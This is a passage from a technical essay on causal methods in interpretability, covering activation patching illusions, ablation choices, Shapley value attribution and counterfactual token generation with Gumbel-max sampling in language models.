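The penalty is smaller when the two states are close together and point in the same direction. Distributed alignment search then minimises its usual error plus a multiple of this penalty. In an experiment on a seven-billion-parameter language model, small multiples of the penalty reduced the distance from natural states without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

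They also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the directions that carry the causal variables. In a small artificial task with ten classes, the earth mover's distance was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with training on this penalty alone. IIA, the usual score, was above 99% for both, so it would not have shown the difference. When they trained the map on one group of classes and tested it on another, the version with the penalty did better. Maps that produced states closer to normal generally transferred better.

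The transfer results are a good reason to measure how far patched states depart from normal ones, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that the remaining departures are harmless. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also pulls patched states towards an average, and in their toy network the average of the two A states is a state that the network classifies as B. The method should work best when the natural states with the same high-level values form a single cluster.

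### The subspace illusion

Patching along a direction can activate a dormant pathway, even when a search chose that direction because patching along it works well. Makelov and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2023, and it became known as an interpretability illusion. In such cases, the patched direction combines a direction that has no effect on later layers with a dormant one, which has the same value on every input but would affect the output if it changed.

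A made-up network with three neurons can illustrate this. Neuron x stores a feature as −1 or 1. Neuron n stores a copy, but nothing downstream uses it. Neuron m is 0 on every input. The output is x + 2m, so it equals x in normal runs.

| Run | x | n | m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Source | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Base with n patched | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Base with m patched | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
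| Base with n and m both patched | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Base patched along n + m | −1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Base patched along x + n | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Patching along n + m gives exactly the source's output, although it doesn't change x, the only neuron that normally determines the output. The base and source differ by 2 in n, and the patch splits this difference between n and m, which pushes m to a value it never has in a normal run. Patching both neurons in full has no effect. When a patch changes the output but a larger patch that contains it doesn't, the smaller one may be pushing the network outside its normal states.

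In the parasite features of the last section, by contrast, the direction that changes the output also varies in normal runs. Sutter and colleagues also point out that their examples join two separate concepts, such as gender and verb number, whereas Makelov and colleagues' illusion uses a disconnected copy of the same feature.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that, in Sutter and colleagues' summary, there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses a network's null space. The last row of the table supports this. The direction x + n also includes the unread neuron, but patching along it moves x from −1 to 1, as a change of input would, and leaves the network in a normal state. Rejecting every direction with a component that later layers ignore would rule out this one for no good reason.

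The reply is therefore right about neuron n, but the problem with n + m comes from neuron m. Grant and colleagues observe that any movement along a direction that doesn't vary across inputs by definition takes the network outside its normal states. A researcher can distinguish the two patches by recording m over many ordinary inputs and checking whether the patched value ever occurs. In a real network, the dormant direction may combine thousands of neurons, so the researcher has to check the patched state as a whole.

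### Three ways to remove a component

A researcher who ablates a component has to put some value in its place, and each common choice asks a different question:

- **Zero ablation:** what would the network do if the component output 0?
- **Mean ablation:** what would it do if the component always output its average, whatever the input?
- **Resampling ablation:** what would it do if the component responded to some other input?

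Resampling ablation is another name for an interchange intervention, as Geiger and colleagues note, usually with a source chosen at random.

The choice can determine whether a component seems to matter. We can test this by ablating K3 in the thirteen-variable network. K3 is 1 when the first pair is unequal and 0 when it is equal, so its average over the sixteen inputs is 0.5. The table shows whether the network still gives the right answer.

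| First pair | Second pair | K3 set to 0 | K3 set to 0.5 | K3 taken from a random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | right | right | right |
| Unequal | Equal | right | right | right |
| Equal | Unequal | right | wrong | wrong half the time |
| Unequal | Unequal | right | right | right |
| **Accuracy** | | **100%** | **75%** | **87.5%** |

A researcher would conclude from zero ablation that the network doesn't need K3, but from mean ablation that K3 accounts for a quarter of its correct answers. K3 only lowers the output, and the output is never too high without it, so setting K3 to zero does no damage. Mean ablation does damage because it holds K3 at 0.5, which makes the network subtract 0.495 even when the first pair is equal. This cancels the small positive output that means "not the same".

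None of the methods avoids abnormal states here. When the first pair is unequal and the second is equal, K1 is 1, and setting K3 to 0 creates a combination that never occurs in a normal run. K3 also never takes its average value of 0.5 on a binary input. Resampling uses only values that K3 does take, but it can combine them with values of the other units that never occur alongside them.

Zero isn't necessarily a neutral value either. Setting both H1 and H2 to 0 makes the later layers treat the first pair as equal, so the network gives the wrong answer exactly when the pair is unequal. Mean ablation sets each to its average of 0.25. The later layers treat the sum of 0.5 as unequal, so the network gives the wrong answer exactly when the pair is equal. Both methods reduce accuracy to 50%, but they fail on opposite halves of the inputs. An ablated network's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret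 without the replacement value, and averaging accuracy over all inputs can hide which ones the component was needed for.

### Can a failed prediction always be explained away?

When an intervention gives an unexpected result, a researcher can blame the causal model or the intervention. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue that blaming the intervention can make a model impossible to refute. They illustrate this with a dialogue between Sofia, who is sure that a quantity A causes a quantity B, and Omar, who has measured both.

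In Omar's data, both quantities average 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Two models fit these figures equally well:

| Model | Equations | Prediction for A if someone sets B to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B | B = A + noise | average stays at 0 |
| B causes A | A = B/2 + noise | average rises to 2.5 |

Sofia tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A too, and tells him to try again without changing A. When he produces B = 5 with A unchanged, she takes it as proof that she was right.

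But she had ruled out every other result. Her prediction has become "if you make B equal 5 without changing A's distribution, A's distribution won't change", which is true whichever quantity causes the other. Someone who believed that B causes A could likewise reject every action that failed to raise A's average to 2.5. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we use a model in this way to determine which actions count as interventions, every model that fits the observed data also passes every experimental test.

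They then consider four desirable requirements for a rule that matches actions to interventions, and prove that any rule that meets all four is circular in this way. They describe several rules that avoid the circularity by not meeting all four, and don't conclude that causal models are untestable. They suggest that scientists usually rely on protocols and background knowledge to decide which actions count as interventions. Their proofs concern causal Bayesian networks, which use conditional probabilities in place of an SCM's equations, but they think the same considerations apply to SCMs.

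Access to the code removes the problem for individual activations. The instruction "Replace H1 with 1 after this line of the program" specifies the intervention without mentioning its effects, and anyone can check that the program made that replacement and changed no other equation. If the output differs from a model's prediction, nobody can defend the model by claiming that the researcher accidentally overwrote K3 as well.

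The problem returns when the variable is a concept, because the alignment map determines which change to the activations counts as setting it. DAS chooses that map by how well the output matches the algorithm's predictions, much as Sofia accepted an action only after it gave the result she expected. If we allow any reversible map, almost any algorithm fits, and the reasoning becomes nearly circular.

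DAS includes a test on new pairs of inputs, a safeguard that Sofia lacked. The algorithm's predictions can fail this test, although parasite features can pass it. The claim is refutable because the researcher commits to a map, and to the kinds of map allowed, before seeing the test results.

The same condition applies to off-range states. When H1 and H2 are both 1, the three-gate circuit gives the wrong answer, and its defender can reply that this state doesn't correspond to any value of B1. The reply is fair if the defender has already limited the claim to states that some input produces, as Geiger and colleagues do. A defender who adds the limit only after a prediction fails could defend any circuit this way.

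## What counts as an outside input

A researcher can defend a simple model of a network by limiting it to states that some input produces, but must then decide which inputs to consider. The thirteen-variable network has only sixteen possible inputs, but nobody could run a language model on every possible text, so every study of a language model uses a selection.

In ordinary causal inference, exogenous variables usually stand for influences that nobody measured. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses a common definition in which every variable has its own random noise term, independent of the others. A network's input is exogenous only in the sense that the network doesn't compute it. The researcher knows the input exactly and usually chose it, and its parts depend strongly on one another. In English text, for example, "San" makes "Francisco" a likely next word.

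Dependence between parts of the input carries over to the activations. In the small network, H1 and H2 depend only on the first two digits, and H3 and H4 only on the last two. If a study uses only inputs in which the digits are equal within both pairs or unequal within both, H1 + H2 always matches H3 + H4 because of how the inputs were chosen, although neither sum affects the other.

### With and without an input distribution

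Geiger and colleagues leave probabilities out of their causal models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead defines the SCM as the network paired with a probability distribution over inputs. The distribution represents the behaviour the researcher wants to explain, such as answering arithmetic prompts or factual questions on some topic. Changing the distribution changes the SCM, even though the network stays the same.

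The two treatments give the same result for any single run, but only the pair determines an average. In the small network, setting H1 and H2 to 0 changes the answer exactly when the first pair is unequal. The answer then changes from "not the same" to "same" if the second pair is equal, and from "same" to "not the same" if it isn't.

The table shows how often the network answers "not the same" on different selections of inputs. The first pair is equal in half the inputs in every row.

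| Inputs | Before | After | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pair equal in half, independently of the first | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Second pair equal in 90%, independently | 50% | 10% | −40 points |
| Second pair equal in 10%, independently | 50% | 90% | +40 points |
| Both pairs equal or both unequal | 0% | 50% | +50 points |
| Exactly one pair equal | 100% | 50% | −50 points |

In the first row and the last two, the two members of each pair are equal half the time, so these rows differ only in the dependence between the pairs. The average effect in the first row is zero even though the intervention changes half of the answers.

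*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which input distribution their explanations cover. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, changing an activation makes a model refuse more harmful requests in a test set, but may not do so for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. They also point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method that learns from those changes can't separate the two.

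If we know the effect for each type of input, we can calculate the average effect over any set of prompts, as long as we know how common each type is in that set. We can't calculate it from the average over a different set. In the small network, the effects for each combination of equal and unequal pairs are enough to work out every row of the table. In a language model, types of input within which the effect is constant are much harder to find. It may also be unclear which distribution of prompts to use, since a chatbot's users can change what they ask from one month to the next.

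### Two inputs that always agree

Dependence between inputs has also led to a dispute about which inputs matter. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a program that computes f(x1, x2) = x1. Both inputs are binary and always equal, and each is 1 half the time. The program does not use x2, but anyone who knows x2 can predict the output perfectly.

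The dispute concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Applied to a program, the method takes the difference between one output and the average output and divides it among the inputs. We start without knowing any input, reveal the inputs one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected output. An input's credit is the average change it causes over all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

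To compute an expected output, we have to assume something about the inputs we haven't revealed. Conditioning uses the values that normally occur together with the revealed ones. Intervening ignores this connection and uses the overall distribution of the unrevealed inputs. For the input (1, 1), the results are:

| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing revealed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
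| Only x1 revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Only x2 revealed | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both revealed | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for x1** | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| **Credit for x2** | **0.25** | **0** |

If we condition on x2 being 1, we learn that x1 is also 1, so we credit x2 with 0.5 if we reveal it first and 0 if we reveal it second. If we intervene instead, we credit x2 with 0 in either order.

Janzing and colleagues defend intervening on inputs by distinguishing a real object's features from the numbers fed into an algorithm. Even if x1 and x2 are equal for every real object, we can run the program on (1, 0). Setting one input by hand cuts its connection to the others, so the others keep their usual distribution. We don't need to know what causes what in the world, because the only causal relation being studied is from the program's inputs to its output.

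The creators of SHAP, a widely used program for computing Shapley values, proposed conditioning in theory but used intervening as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was the correct method and warned others against trying to improve it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) agrees, arguing that conditioning makes correlations between inputs look like causal effects that don't exist.

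Janzing and colleagues also compared the methods on linear models. They defined an input's correct credit as its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is exactly what intervening gives for a linear model. Their finding that intervening came closer to the correct credit therefore shows how accurately the software computes that quantity, but doesn't establish that it is the right one to compute.

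### What the critics object to

An intervention can give a program impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where an intervention can combine "never married" with "husband". Patching can similarly put a network into a state outside its normal range, but here the input itself is abnormal.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show how this can hide bias. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network gave the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. When they measured importance by intervening, the importance of sex fell to zero in the new network, but measuring it by conditioning gave similar results for both networks. A network can predict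 income without using the entry for sex if other entries, such as "husband", reveal it.

The two-input example shows why the methods differ. These three functions give the same output on every input that occurs:

| Function | Credit for x1 and x2, intervening | Credit for x1 and x2, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x2 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

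Intervening can distinguish the functions where conditioning can't, but only by using their outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Those outputs are useful to know if the two inputs might differ later, for instance because one sensor fails.

Frye and colleagues also tested explanations of why a program flags an unusual case. Each case had 20 noisy readings of a hidden quantity that is either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five readings reflected the opposite value, so a good explanation should give those five the most credit. With intervening, a quarter of explanations failed this test when there was very little noise, and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditioning failed far less often. Intervening does worse because it mixes readings from different ordinary cases, and the mixture is itself an outlier. The resulting explanations correctly describe how the program responds to such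 mixtures, but not why it flagged the original case.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that intervening on a program's inputs ignores causes in the world. They imagine a program that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Intervening gives the season no credit, although the season affects the temperature. It also gives the same explanation for a 13 °C day in winter, when that is warm, as in autumn, when that is cool.

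Their alternative is to intervene on the season in a causal model of the world and let the temperature respond, so the season gets credit. If a program instead predicts hotel occupancy from the season and ignores the temperature, the temperature gets no credit, because changing the weather wouldn't change the season. Conditioning would give the unused input credit in both cases, because the correlation between season and temperature is the same. The disadvantage of intervening is that someone has to supply the causal model.

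Martin and Haufe give a medical example of how a correct result can mislead. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and the reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise.

In Martin and Haufe's example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. By Bayes's rule, a patient with a glucose reading of 140 has a 93% chance of diabetes if the carbohydrate figure is 60, but only a 0.5% chance if it is 110. The larger breakfast explains the high reading, so conditioning on the reading makes carbohydrates look protective. Their method sets the glucose level by intervention instead of observing it, which removes the connection between breakfast and diabetes and gives carbohydrates a score of zero. That score is right for someone studying diabetes, but it would hide the fact that a good diagnostic program uses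 the carbohydrate figure to correct the reading.

### Matching the method to the question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. In one example, a bank's loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the rankings were based on intervening. The test was bound to favour intervening, because it also changes one input and leaves the others alone. A real applicant who closes a bank account might change several other entries as well.

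In their other example, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a linear model to predict the response. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 genes because it gives credit to informative genes that the model didn't use. This helps a biologist decide which genes to study.

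We can distinguish three questions by what happens to the other features:

| Question | Other features |
|---|---|
| What would the program output if we entered a different value? | Stay as they are |
| What does this feature tell us about the output in ordinary cases? | Vary with it as they usually do |
| What would the program output if someone changed this feature in the world? | Change only if this feature affects them |

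An SCM of a forward pass is enough to answer the question in the top row. The question in the middle row also requires an input distribution, and the one in the bottom row requires a causal model of the world that produced the input.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which an input can be irrelevant. In the two-input example, the program never uses x2, so x2 is functionally irrelevant. But each input predicts the output perfectly, so neither is statistically irrelevant on its own. Neither adds information once we know the other, so in that sense both are irrelevant, including the one the program uses.

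Fairness rules also define irrelevance in different ways. As Raskutti and colleagues explain, demographic parity requires a program's predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. A program that never reads the attribute can still violate this rule by using other inputs that reveal it.

The choice of sampling method can substantially change how features are ranked. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compared rankings under the two kinds of sampling, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.80–0.82 on insurance data but only 0.47–0.58 on California house prices. The paper recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated.

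### Tokens and what a text is about

A program can exactly replace one token with another. But researchers often want to know how a model responds to something a text conveys, such as its sentiment or the writer's gender. Changing that requires rewriting the text, which can be done in many ways, just as there are many ways to raise total cholesterol.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a dataset of 15,089 texts, for studying such changes. They asked paid workers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews with a different opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise, keeping everything else the same. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five people labelled each text's opinion on the four aspects, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. By majority vote, 99% of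 the edits changed the opinion as intended.

The researchers then trained BERT to predict the overall rating. The table shows the average change in stars when an opinion goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. The aspects rank in the same order in both sets, but BERT's effect is 45% larger for service and 37% larger for ambiance.

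They also used the dataset to test methods that estimate such effects without access to the rewritten texts. Most did no better than a simple baseline that compares the model's predictions for the original review and for a different review with the desired opinions.

In this design, the exogenous variable is the diner's whole experience of the restaurant, which nobody recorded. The workers tried to hold it fixed by editing the diner's review. The labels show whether the other three opinions stayed the same, but not whether the tone, length or wording did. Many edits were extensive, so some of the measured effect may come from changes in these.

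Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid relying on human editors by writing down an SCM of how the texts arise. Their three datasets cover job applications, symptom descriptions, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. In the application data, gender affects an applicant's quality rating only through other variables, such as education and work experience. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the values of these variables and from two exogenous variables, a persona and a template.

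To change the applicant's gender, the researchers keep the persona, template and noise terms fixed, recompute everything that depends on gender, and have GPT-4o write the statement again. The model always picks the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't add differences.

*CEBaB* measures the effect of changing one aspect of a restaurant review while holding the others fixed, whereas *LIBERTy* lets the change affect other variables. For a female applicant, the first approach compares her rating with that of a man who has the same education and experience. The second compares it with the rating she would have received if she had been a man all along, with whatever education and experience would have followed. A model could give equal ratings in the first comparison and very different ones in the second.

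The change of design also affected which explanation methods did well. In earlier tests on *CEBaB*, asking a language model to edit the text had worked better than finding a similar text with the desired property. On *LIBERTy*, the best method for finding a similar text had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for editing. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which *CEBaB* uses as its standard. The new texts are also much longer, averaging over 300 words, which may have contributed to the difference.

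The new standard gives exact effects for the SCM that the researchers wrote, but the researchers don't claim that this SCM describes real job applicants or nurses.

### What the model holds fixed

Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model's predictions respond to demographic changes. They report that GPT-4o responds weakly and believe this reflects post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. The table compares GPT-4o with DeBERTa, a smaller model they trained on the task.

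| | Race, job applications | Gender, job applications | Race, workplace violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4o | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.724 |
| Effect built into the data | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.484 |

In the last column, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models did, which doesn't fit their description. The low figures could come from post-training, but they could also arise because GPT-4o, unlike DeBERTa, had not seen training examples in which race and gender were related to the outcome.

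These experiments can't settle the matter, because they hold each network's training fixed. The usual SCM of a network treats the weights as constants and leaves out the training that produced them. This is reasonable for many purposes, just as a model of a gas grill can leave out oxygen if there is always enough. But we can't use an SCM to find the effect of something it holds constant, so we should include as a variable anything that differs between the cases we want to compare.

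A system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's message, consists of tokens, so it is already part of the input. But if a study uses the same system prompt in every run, its results might not hold under another. If developers will use the model with many system prompts, the study should vary them.

Weights become a variable when a researcher compares a trained network with a copy that has random weights, as in the study of gender bias in GPT-2, or follows a model through training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting only one block of the network or using partly trained versions, because each comparison answers a different question about where a result comes from.

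Training can confound comparisons between networks. Suppose someone studies fifty language models and finds that those with a clearer internal representation of gender give more biased answers. The training data could have caused both. A single network has the same training history every time it runs, so training can't confound the effect of patching that representation.

Training also determines how a network uses correlated inputs. If x1 and x2 always agree, the weights 1 and 0 predict as well as ½ and ½. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights favours the equal weights, because their squares sum to 0.5 instead of 1. Chen and colleagues saw this effect in the gene data. They first used Lasso, a training method that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. When they switched to a method that adds a penalty on squared weights, the model spread its weights over more of the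 group. With the new model, correlated genes received credit even under intervention.

The forward pass shows that a network uses x1 and not x2, but we have to look at training to find out why. We also have to look at training to check Toker and colleagues' explanation for the low scores of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta has released Llama 3.1 in versions from before and after post-training, so researchers could test the explanation by running both on the same pairs of texts.

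## Random sampling and the noise that a causal model must add

In the job-application experiment, Toker and colleagues avoided randomness in the texts by having GPT-4o always pick the most probable token. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random, using the network's probabilities. A separate piece of code, the sampler, makes the draw and adds the token to the text, and then the network runs again. An SCM of the forward pass stops at the probabilities, so we can't use it to work out what a model would have replied if the user had asked something else.

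To include the draw, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give each position in the output its own noise variable:

- probabilities at step i = network(text so far)
- token at step i = sampler(probabilities at step i, noise at step i)
- new text = text so far + token at step i

The noise variables are exogenous and independent of the prompt and of one another. Together with the prompt, they determine the whole reply. We can then use Pearl's three-step recipe to find what the reply would have been under a different prompt, keeping the noise from the actual reply. But many samplers produce the same probabilities, and their counterfactual replies can differ.

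### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

Suppose a model can output only A or B. It gives A a probability of 0.6, and the sampler draws A. If a different prompt had made the probability of A 0.3, would the sampler still have drawn A?

Let the noise U be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose the sampler draws A on the original prompt exactly when U is below 0.6. It drew A, so U was below 0.6. The table compares possible rules for the other prompt.

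| The sampler draws A under the other prompt if | Values of U that give A both times | Chance of drawing A again |
|---|---|---|
| U is below 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 |
| U is between 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 |
| U is above 0.7 | none | 0 |
| a new random number is below 0.3 | (fresh noise) | 0.3 |

Every rule draws A 30% of the time under the other prompt, so we can't tell the rules apart by sampling from each prompt, however many samples we take. We had the same problem with the two models of the pill, which agreed on every randomised trial.

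If the original probability is p and the new one is q, the chance of drawing the same token again with the same noise lies between

max(0, p + q − 1)/p and min(p, q)/p.

For 0.6 and 0.3, this gives a range of 0 to 0.5. The range is much narrower when both probabilities are close to 1. For 0.9 and 0.95, it is 0.94 to 1, so the choice of sampler hardly matters.

Drawing fresh noise avoids the ambiguity because it changes the question. We then measure how often the model outputs A under the other prompt, without using the fact that the sampler drew A this time.

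### Gumbel-max and counterfactual stability

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) faced this problem in medicine. They wanted to find the individual patients whose outcomes would have been different under a treatment policy learned by a computer, and they tested their method on simulated sepsis cases.

A simple way to sample is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each outcome and as long as its probability, and see where U falls. Oberst and Sontag show that the order of the stretches can change the counterfactual. In their example, a change of treatment alters the probabilities of four outcomes:

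| Outcome | Original probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If outcome 2 occurred, U was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the new treatment, that part of the interval belongs to outcome 3 if the outcomes are ordered 1, 2, 3, 4, and to outcome 4 if they are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3. Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the new treatment makes that outcome less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

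They therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can be a different outcome j only if the change multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. This excludes outcome 3 in the example. With only two outcomes, the condition determines the answer, which is 0.5 in the case of A and B.

The Gumbel-max rule satisfies this condition for any number of outcomes. For each token, the sampler draws a separate random number V between 0 and 1 and turns it into noise g = −ln(−ln V), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest value of ln(probability) + g, so each token is picked with exactly its own probability.

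To win again with the same noise, token i must beat every rival under both the old probabilities p and the new probabilities q. If it won the first time, the chance of this is

1 / (pᵢ × sum over all tokens j of max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ)).

Suppose the probabilities of three tokens change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and the sampler originally drew the first token. The terms in the sum are 1, 0.6 and 0.6, so the chance of drawing it again is 1/(0.5 × 2.2), or about 0.91. Otherwise the sampler draws the third token, because only that token's odds against the first have improved.

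Dividing the interval in order would have kept the first token for certain, because its stretch runs from 0 to 0.5 both times. Over all three tokens, Gumbel-max changes 14.5% of draws here, whereas dividing the interval in this order changes 10%. No sampler could change fewer, because 10% of the probability has to move from the second token to the third. But if we put the first token's stretch between the other two, the chance of drawing it again falls to 80%.

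*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defends Gumbel-max with a theory of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In this theory, each option has a fixed score, chance adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score, and the highest total wins. With three or more options, only Gumbel noise makes this process match the standard formula for a language model's probabilities. This result singles out Gumbel-max among samplers that work as Thurstone described, but it gives no reason to think that a model's sampler works that way. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice as an appeal to precedent.

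Other samplers also satisfy counterfactual stability. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether the condition is suitable depends on the application, and that it sometimes allows counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

### Replaying a reply with the same noise

Chatzi and colleagues applied Gumbel-max to two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island, reaches for its gold and ends up with nothing. The researchers changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again.

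The new story departed from the original after a few words when it was sampled with fresh noise, but with the original noise it stayed close until Maeve reached the island, where she was reunited with a lost love. The name had changed the probabilities enough to give the story a happy ending. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the story's last few words.

They also took 2,000 questions from real chatbot conversations, replaced a token in each reply, and regenerated everything after it. Texts made with the original noise were closer to the original replies than texts made with fresh noise. This was also true when they divided the interval instead of using Gumbel-max, although the texts were then less similar. Reusing the noise therefore makes texts more alike even without counterfactual stability.

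Researchers testing for bias had Llama invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the later entries with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose, even though the men and women in the original records had the same median income.

Any correct sampler gives the same distribution of incomes averaged over the noise, so the choice of sampler doesn't change the average effect in such a test. Fresh noise would also give the same average with enough samples. But the share of people whose income would have changed depends on the sampler, so the finding that many incomes stayed the same is partly a result of using Gumbel-max.

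### Recovering the noise from a finished text

Chatzi and colleagues could reuse the noise because they had saved the state of the random number generator at each step. Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method for texts whose noise nobody recorded. For each token in the text, they draw a winning total from the appropriate Gumbel distribution. They then draw totals for all the other tokens in the vocabulary, which must be lower than the winning one. Subtracting the network's scores from the totals leaves a set of noise values that would have produced the text. Many other sets would also have produced it, so the method gives a sample of possible counterfactuals instead of a single answer.

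The researchers used this to look for side effects of changing a model. They edited GPT2-XL with MEMIT, a method that alters a few weight matrices to change a stored fact, to make it place the Louvre in Rome. They then had the original model continue 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences and computed what the edited model would have written with the same noise. The edit distance, or share of the text that has to change to turn one version into the other, was 10–15%, though an edit that affected only the Louvre should have left nearly all of these texts unchanged. The other methods they tested, including steering and further training to follow instructions, were less precise.

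They also tested 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model's versions put it in Rome in 54.6% of cases and left it in Paris in the rest. Some versions also changed other facts. One moved the Louvre's founding from 1308 to 1108 and made its founder a pope.

Gumbel-max alone can't have caused these side effects, since any sampler would have kept every token if the edit hadn't changed the probabilities. But the 10–15% figure depends partly on the sampler, because Gumbel-max can change more draws than necessary. It also depends on how much one changed token alters the text after it.

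### When the same token means something else

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that keeping the noise for each token may not preserve what matters about a choice. In their example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion instead, but in that scene option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the Gumbel noise from the first scene makes "2" more likely in the second, even though hiding was cautious and facing the lion is reckless.

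Their alternative adds a variable for the meaning of the choice, such as whether it is cautious or brave. They infer this variable's noise, use it to work out the counterfactual meaning, and then choose an action that fits that meaning. In the example, this makes the two cautious options more likely.

They tested the method on 250 short biographies by steering GPT-2-XL from writing about men towards writing about women. With token noise, the most probable profession in the counterfactual text differed from the original in 40% of cases. With their method and a classifier trained to recognise professions, it differed in 4%. In a similar test on Reddit comments, the emotion changed in 32% of cases with token noise and 2% with their method.

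The bear and lion example shows that identical tokens can be a poor indicator of similar behaviour. The biography results are weaker evidence, because the method uses the observed profession to choose the new text and so favours keeping that profession. If steering the model towards women also makes it write about different professions, a method that keeps the profession the same hides a real effect. The higher figure is better for measuring that effect, unless the aim is to hold the profession fixed, in which case the lower figure is better.

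### Looking the sampler up

A language model's sampler is a program, so we could read its code, save the random numbers it uses and rerun the system with the same numbers under another prompt. This isn't possible with patients, because nobody can inspect the process that turns probabilities into outcomes for them.

The standard sampler in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, divides each token's probability by a random number from an exponential distribution and picks the token with the largest result. This is equivalent to Gumbel-max, because taking logarithms turns the division into ln(probability) + g, where g is Gumbel noise.

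But vLLM doesn't always use this sampler. Developers often restrict the draw to the most probable tokens, either a fixed number of them (top-k) or enough to reach a given total probability (top-p). On NVIDIA chips that support it, vLLM passes these restricted draws to another library, FlashInfer, unless the request has its own random seed. FlashInfer uses rejection sampling, which proposes tokens until one meets the conditions. A comment in vLLM's code describes the results only as "statistically equivalent" to those of the standard sampler.

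Adding a seed to a request can switch the system to a different sampler. The probabilities stay the same, but the reply the system would have given to another prompt may change. On one type of AMD chip, vLLM uses the same noise for unseeded requests that it processes together if no top-k or top-p limit is set.

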